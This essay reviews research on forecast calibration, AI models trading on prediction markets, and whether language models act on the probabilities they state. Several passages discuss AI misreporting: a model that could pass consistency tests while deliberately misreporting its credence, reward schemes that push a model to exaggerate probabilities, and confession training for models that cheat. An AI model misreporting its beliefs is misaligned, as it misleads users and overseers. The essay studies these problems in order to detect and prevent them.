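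Full calibration is impractical when a model has to distinguish between many possible outcomes, such as skin diseases, because the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement, decision calibration, which takes far fewer examples if decision-makers choose among a limited number of actions. Their method improved decisions based on a skin lesion classifier.

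They assume that a decision-maker's losses don't depend directly on the features of the case. A trader's losses do, because the price is different for each contract. But she can apply the same idea by checking her purchases and sales separately. If her average forecast for the contracts she buys equals the share that pay out, her average profit on them is

average forecast − average price.

This must be positive before fees, because she buys only when the price is below her forecast. The same is true of sales. If she trades more of some contracts than others, she has to weight each forecast and result by the size of the trade. In the opening example, the contracts she buys pay out 15 percentage points less often than she forecast, and those she sells pay out 15 points more often. She might notice an error that large after 50 purchases, when chance typically moves the share that pay out by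 about 7 points, but noticing an error of 5 points would take many more.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) points out that forecasts can have a tiny calibration error by the measures common in machine learning and still be unsafe to act on. In an extreme case, a model might give 0.5001 to every event that won't happen and 0.4999 to every event that will. If half the events happen, these forecasts are almost identical to a calibrated forecast of 0.5, but anyone who uses them to trade at $0.50 loses 50 cents on every trade.

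Gopalan and colleagues study a measure called calibration decision loss, which is the most that any decision-maker could gain by adjusting the forecasts before acting on them. No finite amount of data is enough to estimate it if every adjustment is allowed. Estimation becomes feasible if adjustments must keep the forecasts in the same order, as several standard recalibration methods do. However, the measure would not detect the forecaster's problem in the opening example. It is zero for her because the decision-makers it considers do not face varying prices.

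*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proposes acting cautiously on whatever guarantee the forecasts offer. Suppose a trader knows only that 60 of the 100 events will happen, and not how they divide between the two prices. If she buys the cheaper contracts and sells the more expensive ones, she could lose up to $27.50. But if she sells all 100, she receives $62.50 and pays out $60, making $2.50 whichever events happen. Overall calibration is useful here, but only for a decision about all the contracts together.

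### AI forecasters and market returns

Prophet Arena is a benchmark in which AI models forecast the probabilities of real events on prediction markets. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) used it in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* to evaluate 23 models on 1,367 events. They calculated each model's Brier score, its calibration error (the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happened) and its market return. To calculate the return, they simulated spending $1 on the side of each contract that the model's forecast favoured. A return of 0.9 means the model got back 90 cents for each dollar.

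| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Market return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest calibration error of the five models but only the third-best Brier score. Grok-4 was second by Brier score and fourth by return. The returns are uncertain enough that some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, all five models had a lower calibration error than the market, and GPT-5's Brier score was also slightly better than the market's, but none broke even.

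Models that controlled their own trading lost money too. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026, and the models lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent. On Polymarket, where the models could search for markets themselves, the average loss was only 1.1 per cent over a shorter period. Models that did more research did not get better results.

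### Matching the bet to the score

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, explain how accuracy and profit can come apart even without fees. One of their examples has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | $0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.32 | $0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.04 | $0.10 | 0.80 |

The forecast and the prices are both badly wrong, but the forecast is slightly closer to the truth by the Brier score. A bettor who follows the Kelly criterion divides her money in proportion to the forecast, spending 64 cents of each dollar on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C. She gets back an average of 72 cents for each dollar she bets.

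Gu and colleagues blame the loss on the Kelly criterion's assumption that the forecast is correct. But the forecaster is accurate only by the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the forecaster does much worse than the market, because it gave C a probability of only 0.04. A Kelly bettor's long-run growth depends on the logarithmic score. If a forecast beats the market by that score and there are no trading costs, Kelly betting is profitable on average.

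An inaccurate forecaster can also make money. If an event has a probability of 0.6, a contract paying $1 if it happens costs $0.50, and the forecast is 0.9, the price is closer to the true probability than the forecast is. But someone who buys because of the forecast still makes an average of 10 cents per contract, because the true probability is also above the price.

Gu and colleagues' main theorem pairs each proper scoring rule with its own way of betting. For the Brier score and a single yes-or-no event, the bettor should buy contracts in proportion to p − q, where p is her forecast and q is the price, and sell if this is negative. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she buys 2(p − q) contracts, her profit is

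2(p − q)(x − q) = [(q − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − q)².

The part in square brackets is how much her forecast beats the market by the Brier score. The last term measures how far her forecast is from the market's, and it is never negative. So if she beats the market on average, she makes a profit, as long as her trades don't move the price too much. In the 0.9 example, her forecast scores 0.08 worse than the market, but the disagreement term is 0.16, so she still makes 0.08.

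Bet sizes matter when a forecaster trades on several events. Suppose ten contracts each cost $0.50. On nine of them she forecasts 0.55 and the true probability is 0.45, and on the tenth she correctly forecasts 0.9. She beats the market by the Brier score overall, but if she buys one of each contract, she loses 5 cents on average. If she instead bets in proportion to her disagreement with the market, the tenth bet is eight times as large as each of the others, and she makes a profit on average. Gu and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial changes such as multiplying every bet by the same amount, no different strategy guarantees a profit whenever the forecaster beats the market by the chosen score. The guarantee is only that average profit will be positive, and it doesn't cover the size of the profit or the risk involved.

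They then simulated bets on 94,453 forecasts from 18 AI forecasters, some of which were the same model with different prompts. The simulation used actual market prices but assumed that the bets would not move them. Returns from the Brier strategy divide into the two parts of the formula, here as percentages of the money spent:

| Forecaster | From accuracy | From disagreement | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
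| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |

These results come from one of several prompts. GPT-5.5 made money despite being less accurate than the market. Returns also depended heavily on the betting method. With equal bets on every market, Claude Fable 5's forecasts would have returned about 2 per cent instead of 29. Betting only on the largest disagreement in each group of related markets would have lost about 19 per cent, and Kelly betting would have lost everything. The Kelly test was severe because it staked the bettor's wealth on one market after another and let her borrow to bet more.

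Good calibration did not ensure a profit. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of 0.013 and lost 4.4 per cent, even with the betting strategy that suited it best. DeepSeek R1 had an error of 0.100 and lost about the same, 5.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error close to GPT-5.2's, 0.011, but made 17.5 per cent.

GPT-5.2 was in a group of models whose bets won less often the more the models disagreed with the market. They won over half of their bets when the disagreement was small, but fewer than 30 per cent when it reached 50 percentage points. Bets on cheap contracts can be profitable even if they usually lose, but every model in this group lost money overall. The optimiser's curse would produce this pattern if large disagreements were mostly the models' own mistakes.

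Gu and colleagues also let Gemini 3 trade on Kalshi for 26 days with $200 of real money. It finished with $360.67, a return of 80 per cent, which falls to 24 per cent without the three best and three worst trades. One short run with little money is weak evidence that the strategy would keep working, though the run did include real fees and price gaps.

### Does the forecaster need a second probability?

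The forecaster in the opening example loses money because her credence ignores the price of each contract. Her 0.6 is correct for the events as a whole, but given a price of $0.50 the probability is 0.45. She knows the price, so she should report 0.45 and use it to bet. The gambler with the forged banknotes was different because she had already used all her evidence and still had to bet at odds that didn't match her credence.

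The finer probability may be hard to find. A trader might know that her forecasts have had better Brier scores than the market's without knowing how far to trust any one of them. Gu and colleagues' strategy lets her bet without working that out. She still relies on the belief that her forecasts will keep scoring better than the market's, and she needs a reason to think so.

In an AI system, one component may produce the forecast and another decide how to act on it. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an AI forecaster fixed and changed only how the system selected its bets, sized them and limited its risk. This improved the results in a modest number of simulated trades. In such a system, the language model might forecast 0.6 when the market price is $0.50. The system might still sell, because its past trades show that similar forecasts at that price come true 45 per cent of the time. If someone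 then asks the system how likely the event is, it should answer 0.45.

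## Do AI models act on the probabilities they state?

A language model might put a patient's risk of heart disease at 30 per cent in one conversation, and in another give a diagnosis that makes sense only if the risk is much higher. It generates both answers as text, and nothing guarantees that they come from the same estimate. A model's elicited probability is the number it gives when asked how likely an event is. To test whether this number guides the model's actions, researchers give the model a decision that depends on the event and check whether its choice is consistent with the number.

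### Bets and penalties

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, had seven models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They asked each model for its probability, then told it the site's probability, offered it bets at those odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should buy a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens when the ticket is priced at 50p, and bet against the event when it is priced at 90p. Even the most consistent model bet on the side favoured by its own probability no more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own probabilities more often than not.

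The models could usually tell which side to take when the probability was obvious. In a warm-up with a fair coin priced at 0.25 or 0.75, six of the seven always bet on the right side. Adjusting to the market price doesn't explain the mistakes either. A model that started at 0.7 might reasonably treat a price of 0.5 as evidence and lower its probability, but it should still bet on the event unless it moves all the way to 0.5, where it has no reason to bet on either side. The size of the bets is harder to judge, because Pal and colleagues compared them with the best bets for the probability each model gave before it saw the price.

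In two other tests, models were only moderately more likely to use a search tool when they were unsure of an answer, and when a user challenged their answers, they sometimes gave up confident ones and defended doubtful ones. Across the three tests, a model's consistency correlated only weakly with its calibration (an average rank correlation of 0.17) and more strongly with its accuracy on the task (0.51).

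Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a quiz with penalties. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and declining to answer scores 0. A model should answer only if its confidence is at least

λ / (1 + λ),

which is the fruit grower's threshold again. With a penalty of 10 the threshold is 0.91, and with a penalty of 100 it is 0.99. On a very hard exam, the models answered almost every question however high the penalty went. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they had the number they needed but did not use it.

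When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold rule to the models' own stated confidence, all ten models' scores improved. GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for penalty size, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 for penalties of 10 or more. But every score was still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The models were too confident as well as too willing to answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of being right.

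In a small pilot with more encouraging results, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave three models a fictional currency and had them bet on whether other models had answered maths and logic questions correctly. Bets of 1,000 coins or fewer were right 74 per cent of the time, and bets of 40,000 or more were right 99 per cent of the time, so the size of a bet was clearly a guide to how likely it was to be right. But Todasco did not ask the models for probabilities, so we don't know whether their bets would have matched the probabilities they would have stated.

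### What a diagnosis adds to a stated probability

It is easy to check whether a model's bet fits the probability it states, because the payoffs are explicit. Whether to diagnose an illness also depends on how bad a missed illness is compared with a false alarm, and we don't usually know how a model weighs these. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests that work without this information. The tests require only that the value of a diagnosis depends on the diagnosis and whether the patient is ill, not on other facts about the patient.

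One study tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. Two used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used expert-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. For each of 200 patients per task, the model gave a probability of the condition in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not simply base its choice on the number it had just written.

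The first test is of sufficiency. If the stated probability contains everything the model has to go on, then its choice should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill:

P(ill | stated probability, choice) = P(ill | stated probability).

Suppose a model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, of whom 10 are ill. The stated probability is perfectly calibrated for the group, but the model's diagnoses separate ill patients from healthy ones better than that probability does, because the model used information that it did not report.

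All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by an average of 15 per cent for Llama, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16 per cent, and smallest for fever, at 2 per cent. Adding the choice still reduced the error after the probabilities were recalibrated.

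A model can fail without concealing anything. Someone who rounds the probabilities she reports to the nearest 10 per cent would also fail, since her choices could still depend on the difference between 0.26 and 0.34, both of which she would report as 0.3. Random error in the reports would have a similar effect.

The second test checks monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift steadily towards options that are worth more if the patient is ill than if she is not. With three options, no single option has to become steadily more common. For example, a model might decline to decide more often as the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, then less often as it approaches 1. Let q(a) be how often the model chooses option a at a given stated probability, and let d(a) be the option's value if the patient is ill minus its value if she is not. The sum of q(a) × d(a)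 over the options should rise with the stated probability.

The researchers do not know d, so they look for any values that would make the sum rise across five groups of patients, ordered from lowest to highest stated probability. In nine of the 16 combinations, it clearly rose at every step. In six, the results were also compatible with no increase at some step. In the remaining one, Llama's choices in the fever task broke the rule.

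### What passing would prove

These tests do not require a perfectly rational agent. Yamin and colleagues allow for one that chooses the frequencies q(a) to maximise

(the sum of q(a) × expected utility of a) − C(q),

where C is a cost that can make its choices somewhat random or keep them close to a default. They prove that a set of answers passes both tests exactly when an agent of roughly this kind, whose credences were the stated probabilities, could have produced it. A model that passes is therefore indistinguishable, on those cases, from some near-rational agent that reports honestly. But it may not be such an agent, and they accept that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting.

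Even a simple form of misreporting could pass both tests. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever its own estimate is above 0.4, but always reports half its estimate. The report contains the same information as the estimate, and the choices still shift in the right direction. An observer who believed the reports would infer a threshold of 0.2 and, by the threshold formula, conclude that the model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, rather than one and a half times as bad. The reports would be poorly calibrated, but that would not prove misreporting, because a model that reported its own estimates would also be poorly calibrated if it underestimated the risks.

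We could not separate the householder's credence in a fire from the value she put on money after one by looking only at her choices, and the same problem arises with AI models. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, argues that we have to assume some standard of how a rational agent would behave, because any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. Researchers can detect the halved reports if they tell the model the penalty for each mistake and it follows those instructions.

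### One belief behind sixteen answers

If one report is a noisy reading of a model's belief, it makes sense to take several. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) collected 16 outputs from each of nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The outputs were a numerical probability, two coarser ratings and 13 yes-or-no decisions. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

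They then fitted a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, to all the outputs for a case. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log odds of saying yes = α + β × (log odds of z),

with β above zero. The values of α and β are fixed for each kind of decision, so only z can explain why a model says yes about one patient and no about another. If its answers were unrelated to each other, no value of z would predict them well.

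Smolin and Wilder inferred z from a model's probability ratings and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the ratings, testing both on cases they had not used for fitting. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get 50 per cent, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability worked well.

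Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent wordings. A model might be told to say yes if the probability was above 1/3, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. All three imply a threshold of 1/3. Weaker models used different thresholds for different wordings, often a higher one for bets, while the strongest models stayed close to the instructed threshold in every wording. The weaker models' choices still varied with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities.

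A model's belief can also change while it reasons. In a further experiment, two models reasoned about the same case several times and stated a probability several times after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. If a test elicits the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, a model may therefore seem inconsistent even though it acts consistently within each, because it reached different conclusions in the two.

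### When only the stakes change

To avoid that problem, the model can state its probability again when it decides. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small models of the kind an organisation might run on its own computers. In one example, a 27-year-old student has passed none of his courses. The researchers first ask the model for the probability that he will drop out, and average five answers. In a new conversation, they tell it that unnecessary support would cost 100 and that failing to help a student who drops out would cost 1,000. The model then states a probability again and decides whether to intervene. The threshold for intervening is 100 / (100 + 1,000), or about 0.09.

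The model can go wrong in two ways. Belief distortion is the difference between its original probability and the one it states when it decides. Belief-conditional decision error is how often its choice is wrong given the probability it states at that moment. Suppose its original estimate was 0.20:

| Probability stated with the decision | Choice | Belief distortion | Decision error? |
|---|---|---|---|
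| 0.20 | intervene | 0 | no |
| 0.20 | do nothing | 0 | yes |
| 0.05 | do nothing | 0.15 | no |
| 0.05 | intervene | 0.15 | yes |

In the last row, the two errors cancel out, so the model makes the choice its original estimate supports. Someone who checked only the final choice would miss both errors.

The researchers used 200 cases from 20 subjects, five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing the decision. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. Larger models were hardly better. The models' stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24 when they were shown the costs, after allowing for random variation between answers. With step-by-step reasoning, three of the models reduced their decision errors to between 5 and 8 per cent, but the others still made many.

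Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to repeat its own original probability and take the action that it implied. They did not train it on actual outcomes, so the training aimed at consistency and could not correct a poor estimate. Training for short answers cut belief distortion to between 0.02 and 0.12. Training with written reasoning worked best for decisions. After it, three models misapplied the costs less than 2 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of description.

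The two skills transferred differently. The models' probabilities stayed almost as stable when the costs were described in new ways, but moved two or three times as much on new subjects. They applied the costs well on new subjects, but models trained to give short answers still got 16 to 43 per cent of their decisions wrong when an entire type of description, such as bets or trades, was new. This suggests they had partly learned to recognise particular kinds of problem.

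To decide well, a model needs all the costs as well as a good probability estimate. When the researchers replaced a cost with an irrelevant detail, such as how many minutes an intervention takes, untrained models giving short answers correctly identified what information they had in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, five of the six models did so in at least 93 per cent. Most of the models did best when one trained copy checked that the costs were complete and another made the decision.

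### How much could a bookmaker win?

A model's stated probabilities may also conflict with each other, so it can't act on all of them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured this conflict by calculating the profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting at a model's probabilities. They asked 15 models 14 overlapping questions about the next day's return on a share, with a separate conversation for each question. The returns were in standard deviations, a measure of how much the share usually moves.

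In one especially bad set of answers, a model gave these probabilities:

| Return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two forecasts should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. A bookmaker could buy £1 tickets on the first two for about 78p and sell one on the third for about 82p. Whatever the share did, the payouts would cancel and he would keep 3.3p, or 1.1p per ticket. This matches the smallest change that would make the forecasts consistent, which is to raise each of the first two by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011.

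The average guaranteed profit per £1 of tickets ranged from 0.2p for GPT-OSS-120B to 20p for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two shares or several days. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, also made it less coherent. Asking all 14 questions together almost eliminated the incoherence.

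These profits are hypothetical, because they assume that a model would accept bets at the probabilities it states, and Pal and colleagues' models often did not. But a system can misuse conflicting probabilities even if nobody bets against it. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model designed to return probabilities for automated decisions. The researchers asked for the probability that a label applied to a text and, separately, the probability that it did not. The two should add up to 1, but Jev's totals were off by an average of 0.064. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, the average error was 0.122 when it wrote out the probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers took them from its probabilities of starting its answer with "yes" or "no". By the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A system that acted on such answers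 would act differently depending on how the question was worded.

Being coherent and acting on one's probabilities are separate abilities. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability for a condition matched the average of its probabilities for different kinds of patient. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

### Errors or justified differences?

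The gambler with the forged notes was right to bet at odds that differed from her credence, because her winnings would be worthless. Few of the AI models have a similar reason to act on a probability that differs from their credence. In the quiz and the student case, the researchers state the payoffs, each decision is separate from the others, and no other copy's choice affects the result. The action-guiding probability should therefore equal the model's credence. If a model's stated probability is 0.2, the threshold for acting is 0.09, and the model does nothing, it has made a mistake.

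Some of the mismatches may have better explanations. Smolin and Wilder point out that a model might demand a higher probability before betting because it is averse to risk. In the student case, a model that plans to intervene could reasonably lower its probability that he will drop out, since the support is meant to prevent that. It would then be estimating what will happen if it intervenes, which is a different question. This explanation can't account for a model's choice contradicting the probability it has just stated, or for its answer changing with the wording of a question.

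The errors also seem to shrink as models improve. Pal and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study was from the GPT-5.6 family. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but stronger models tended to make smaller errors within Smolin and Wilder's study too.

### Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem

AI models can face linked decisions in practice, because many copies of one model may receive the same prompt. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven leading models about Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem. All seven gave Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads and chose to take only the closed box.

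If the models took one box because they followed evidential decision theory (EDT), these answers would fit together badly, since a thirder who follows EDT pays only 1/5 for a bet on heads and is open to a Dutch book. But the models may have had another reason. With $1,001 in place of the million dollars, four of them still took one box, two switched to taking both and one declined to answer. EDT recommends taking both in this version if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, because one box is worth about $991 and both are worth about $1,010. Grok 4 calculated almost exactly these values and still took one box.

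The author also asked the models whether they would smoke if smoking were harmless but a gene caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. Six said they would, which a simple version of EDT advises against, and the seventh declined to answer. The author thinks the answers most resemble functional decision theory, which is related to updateless decision theory and has an agent choose as if it were settling the output of its own decision procedure. However, these puzzles are famous, and the models may have repeated popular answers from their training data. The author asked for opinions and didn't offer bets on Beauty's coin, so we can't tell whether the models would pay 1/3 for a bet on heads.

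Some evidence suggests that a model's opinions and behaviour differ here too. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate, but each does better by defecting if the other's choice is fixed. Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her choice is evidence of the prediction should cooperate for the same reason. Yet jacktlab, in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, reports pilot results in which models were less inclined to cooperate than to take one box. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that telling models how similar they are to each other can induce them to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to questions about Newcomb-like problems.

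Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built DTBench, a larger test of such reasoning. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Separating the two makes sense because a model can understand what each theory recommends without following either.

Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the model Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to causal decision theory after trial-and-error training in this game, even in answers to abstract questions. A developer who only wanted to improve a model's play could therefore change the price the model would put on Beauty's bet without changing its credence in heads.

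## How can an evaluator score honesty and decisions separately?

Suppose an AI model advises a fruit grower about frost and decides whether to cover his trees. The model is honest if the probability it reports matches its credence, accurate if its credence matches how often frost comes, and a good decision-maker if its choice follows from its credence and the costs. It can fail in any one of these respects alone. If frost comes on 30 per cent of nights like tonight, and covering the trees is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1, the separate failures look like this:

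| What goes wrong | Credence | Report | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 | covers the trees |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.8 | covers the trees |
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.05 | leaves them bare |
| Decision | 0.3 | 0.3 | leaves them bare |

An evaluator who looked only at the grower's losses would miss the dishonest report. He also couldn't tell which model needs to forecast the weather more accurately and which needs to learn to use the costs.

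Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, drew a similar distinction for weather forecasters. A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's judgment, has quality if it matches the weather, and has value if it benefits the people who use it. Value depends on the users' choices as well as the forecast. Consistency is the hardest to measure, because the evaluator must know what the forecaster thought. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used Murphy's scheme to study forecasts but could not assess consistency with their data.

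### Who should weigh the costs?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot accept or reject a hypothesis without considering the stakes. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine give a probability of 0.99 that it contains no live virus. That might be enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, she uses too low a standard for the doctor, but rejecting it to meet the doctor's standard would be wrong for the vet. She should give both of them the same probability and let each weigh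 the consequences of a mistake.

Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99. Jeffrey responded that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypothesis, including one about probabilities, but he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations without giving probabilities for them.

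Rudner is right that the stakes affect a forecaster's work, since they help determine how many samples are worth testing. But they give her no reason to state a number she doesn't believe, and that is enough for an evaluator to score her honesty separately from any decision based on her forecast. The meteorologist Daniel Wilks likewise considers probability forecasts essential for separating the forecaster's role from the decision-maker's.

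### Paying for results

Rewarding a forecaster for the user's results undoes this separation. Suppose the user loses 9 from a miss and 1 from a false alarm. He should act whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but he acts only when the reported probability is above 0.5. The forecaster's credence is 0.2.

| Report | What the user does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | nothing | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 |
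| Anything above 0.5 | acts | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

If the developer rewards the model for keeping the user's costs down, the model earns more reward by reporting 0.6, or even 0.99, than by reporting its credence of 0.2. It has the same incentive to exaggerate any credence between 0.1 and 0.5. The exaggeration helps this user but harms another user for whom both mistakes cost 1. He should act only above 0.5, so falsely reporting 0.6 raises his expected cost from 0.2 to 0.8.

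Adding an accuracy score to the reward doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the model's penalty is its Brier loss plus w times the user's cost. If it raises a credence p to a report just above 0.5, it adds about (0.5 − p)² to its expected Brier loss and saves the user

9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1.

For a credence of 0.2, these amounts are 0.09 and 1, so the model gains by exaggerating if w is above 0.09. For a credence of 0.45, they are 0.0025 and 3.5, so it gains if w is above about 0.0007. However small w is, the model will exaggerate credences that are close enough to 0.5.

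A related engineering problem arises in decision-focused learning, which trains a forecasting model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. The motive, according to *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), is that more accurate predictions do not, in general, produce better decisions. But *DFF* (2025) warns that predictions trained directly on decisions can deviate so far that they lose their physical meaning.

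Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, show how this happens with a battery that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. If the battery wastes no energy, only differences between prices matter, so training on its profits cannot correct a forecast that is too high by the same amount all day. Suppose the actual prices are 5 and 10, trading costs 4, and the model forecasts 7 and 14. The forecast difference of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery trades and earns 1. The price can't legally exceed 10, so the operator might reduce the forecast of 14 to 10. This makes the forecast more accurate, but the difference is only 3, so the battery stays idle and earns nothing. The operator's mistake is treating a number trained for one decision as a report of the price. Mukherjee and Panda suggest taking the general price level from a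 separate model. Over 1,158 days in the Indian market, a plain average of three statistical forecasts led to better decisions than any of the five decision-focused versions they tried.

### Keeping the rewards apart

The simplest remedy is to score the model's reports alone. Under the Brier score, a model with a credence of 0.2 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.2, provided the report doesn't affect the event. But the user acts only on reports above 0.5, so his expected loss remains 1.8.

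Telling the user that his threshold should be 0.1 corrects his mistake and removes the model's incentive to exaggerate. No report then gives him a lower expected cost than the honest one. But reports of 0.2 and 0.9 give him the same expected cost because both are above the threshold, so the developer still needs the Brier score to make the model precise. The two rewards no longer conflict, so she can add them with any weights. This works only if she and the user agree about his costs.

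A third option is for the model to report a probability and also recommend an act. The developer scores the probability with the Brier score and the recommendation by the user's results. The model can then report 0.2 and still recommend the precaution without hurting either score, as long as the user follows the recommendation and doesn't react to the number. An evaluator can also check whether the recommendation follows from the probability. The drawback is that the model now judges for the user how bad each kind of error would be, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid. If the model lacks that information, it can use the 0.2 alone to advise taking the precaution if a miss would be more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

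OpenAI has tried a similar separation for honesty about misconduct. *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a second output in which it admits any undesirable behaviour. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and that the model keeps whatever reward its main answer earned, even if it confesses to having cheated. They compare this to an "anonymous tip line". The method needs a grader who can recognise an honest confession, whereas a forecast can eventually be scored against what happened.

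### Training on scores and on profits

Several groups have trained language models on forecast scores. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of that size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

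All strictly proper scoring rules make the same report optimal, but they don't produce the same forecaster. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one model with five such rules and tested them on 965 questions. These are some of the results:

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
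| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| A rule that concentrates on probabilities near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The main comparison used one training run per rule, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

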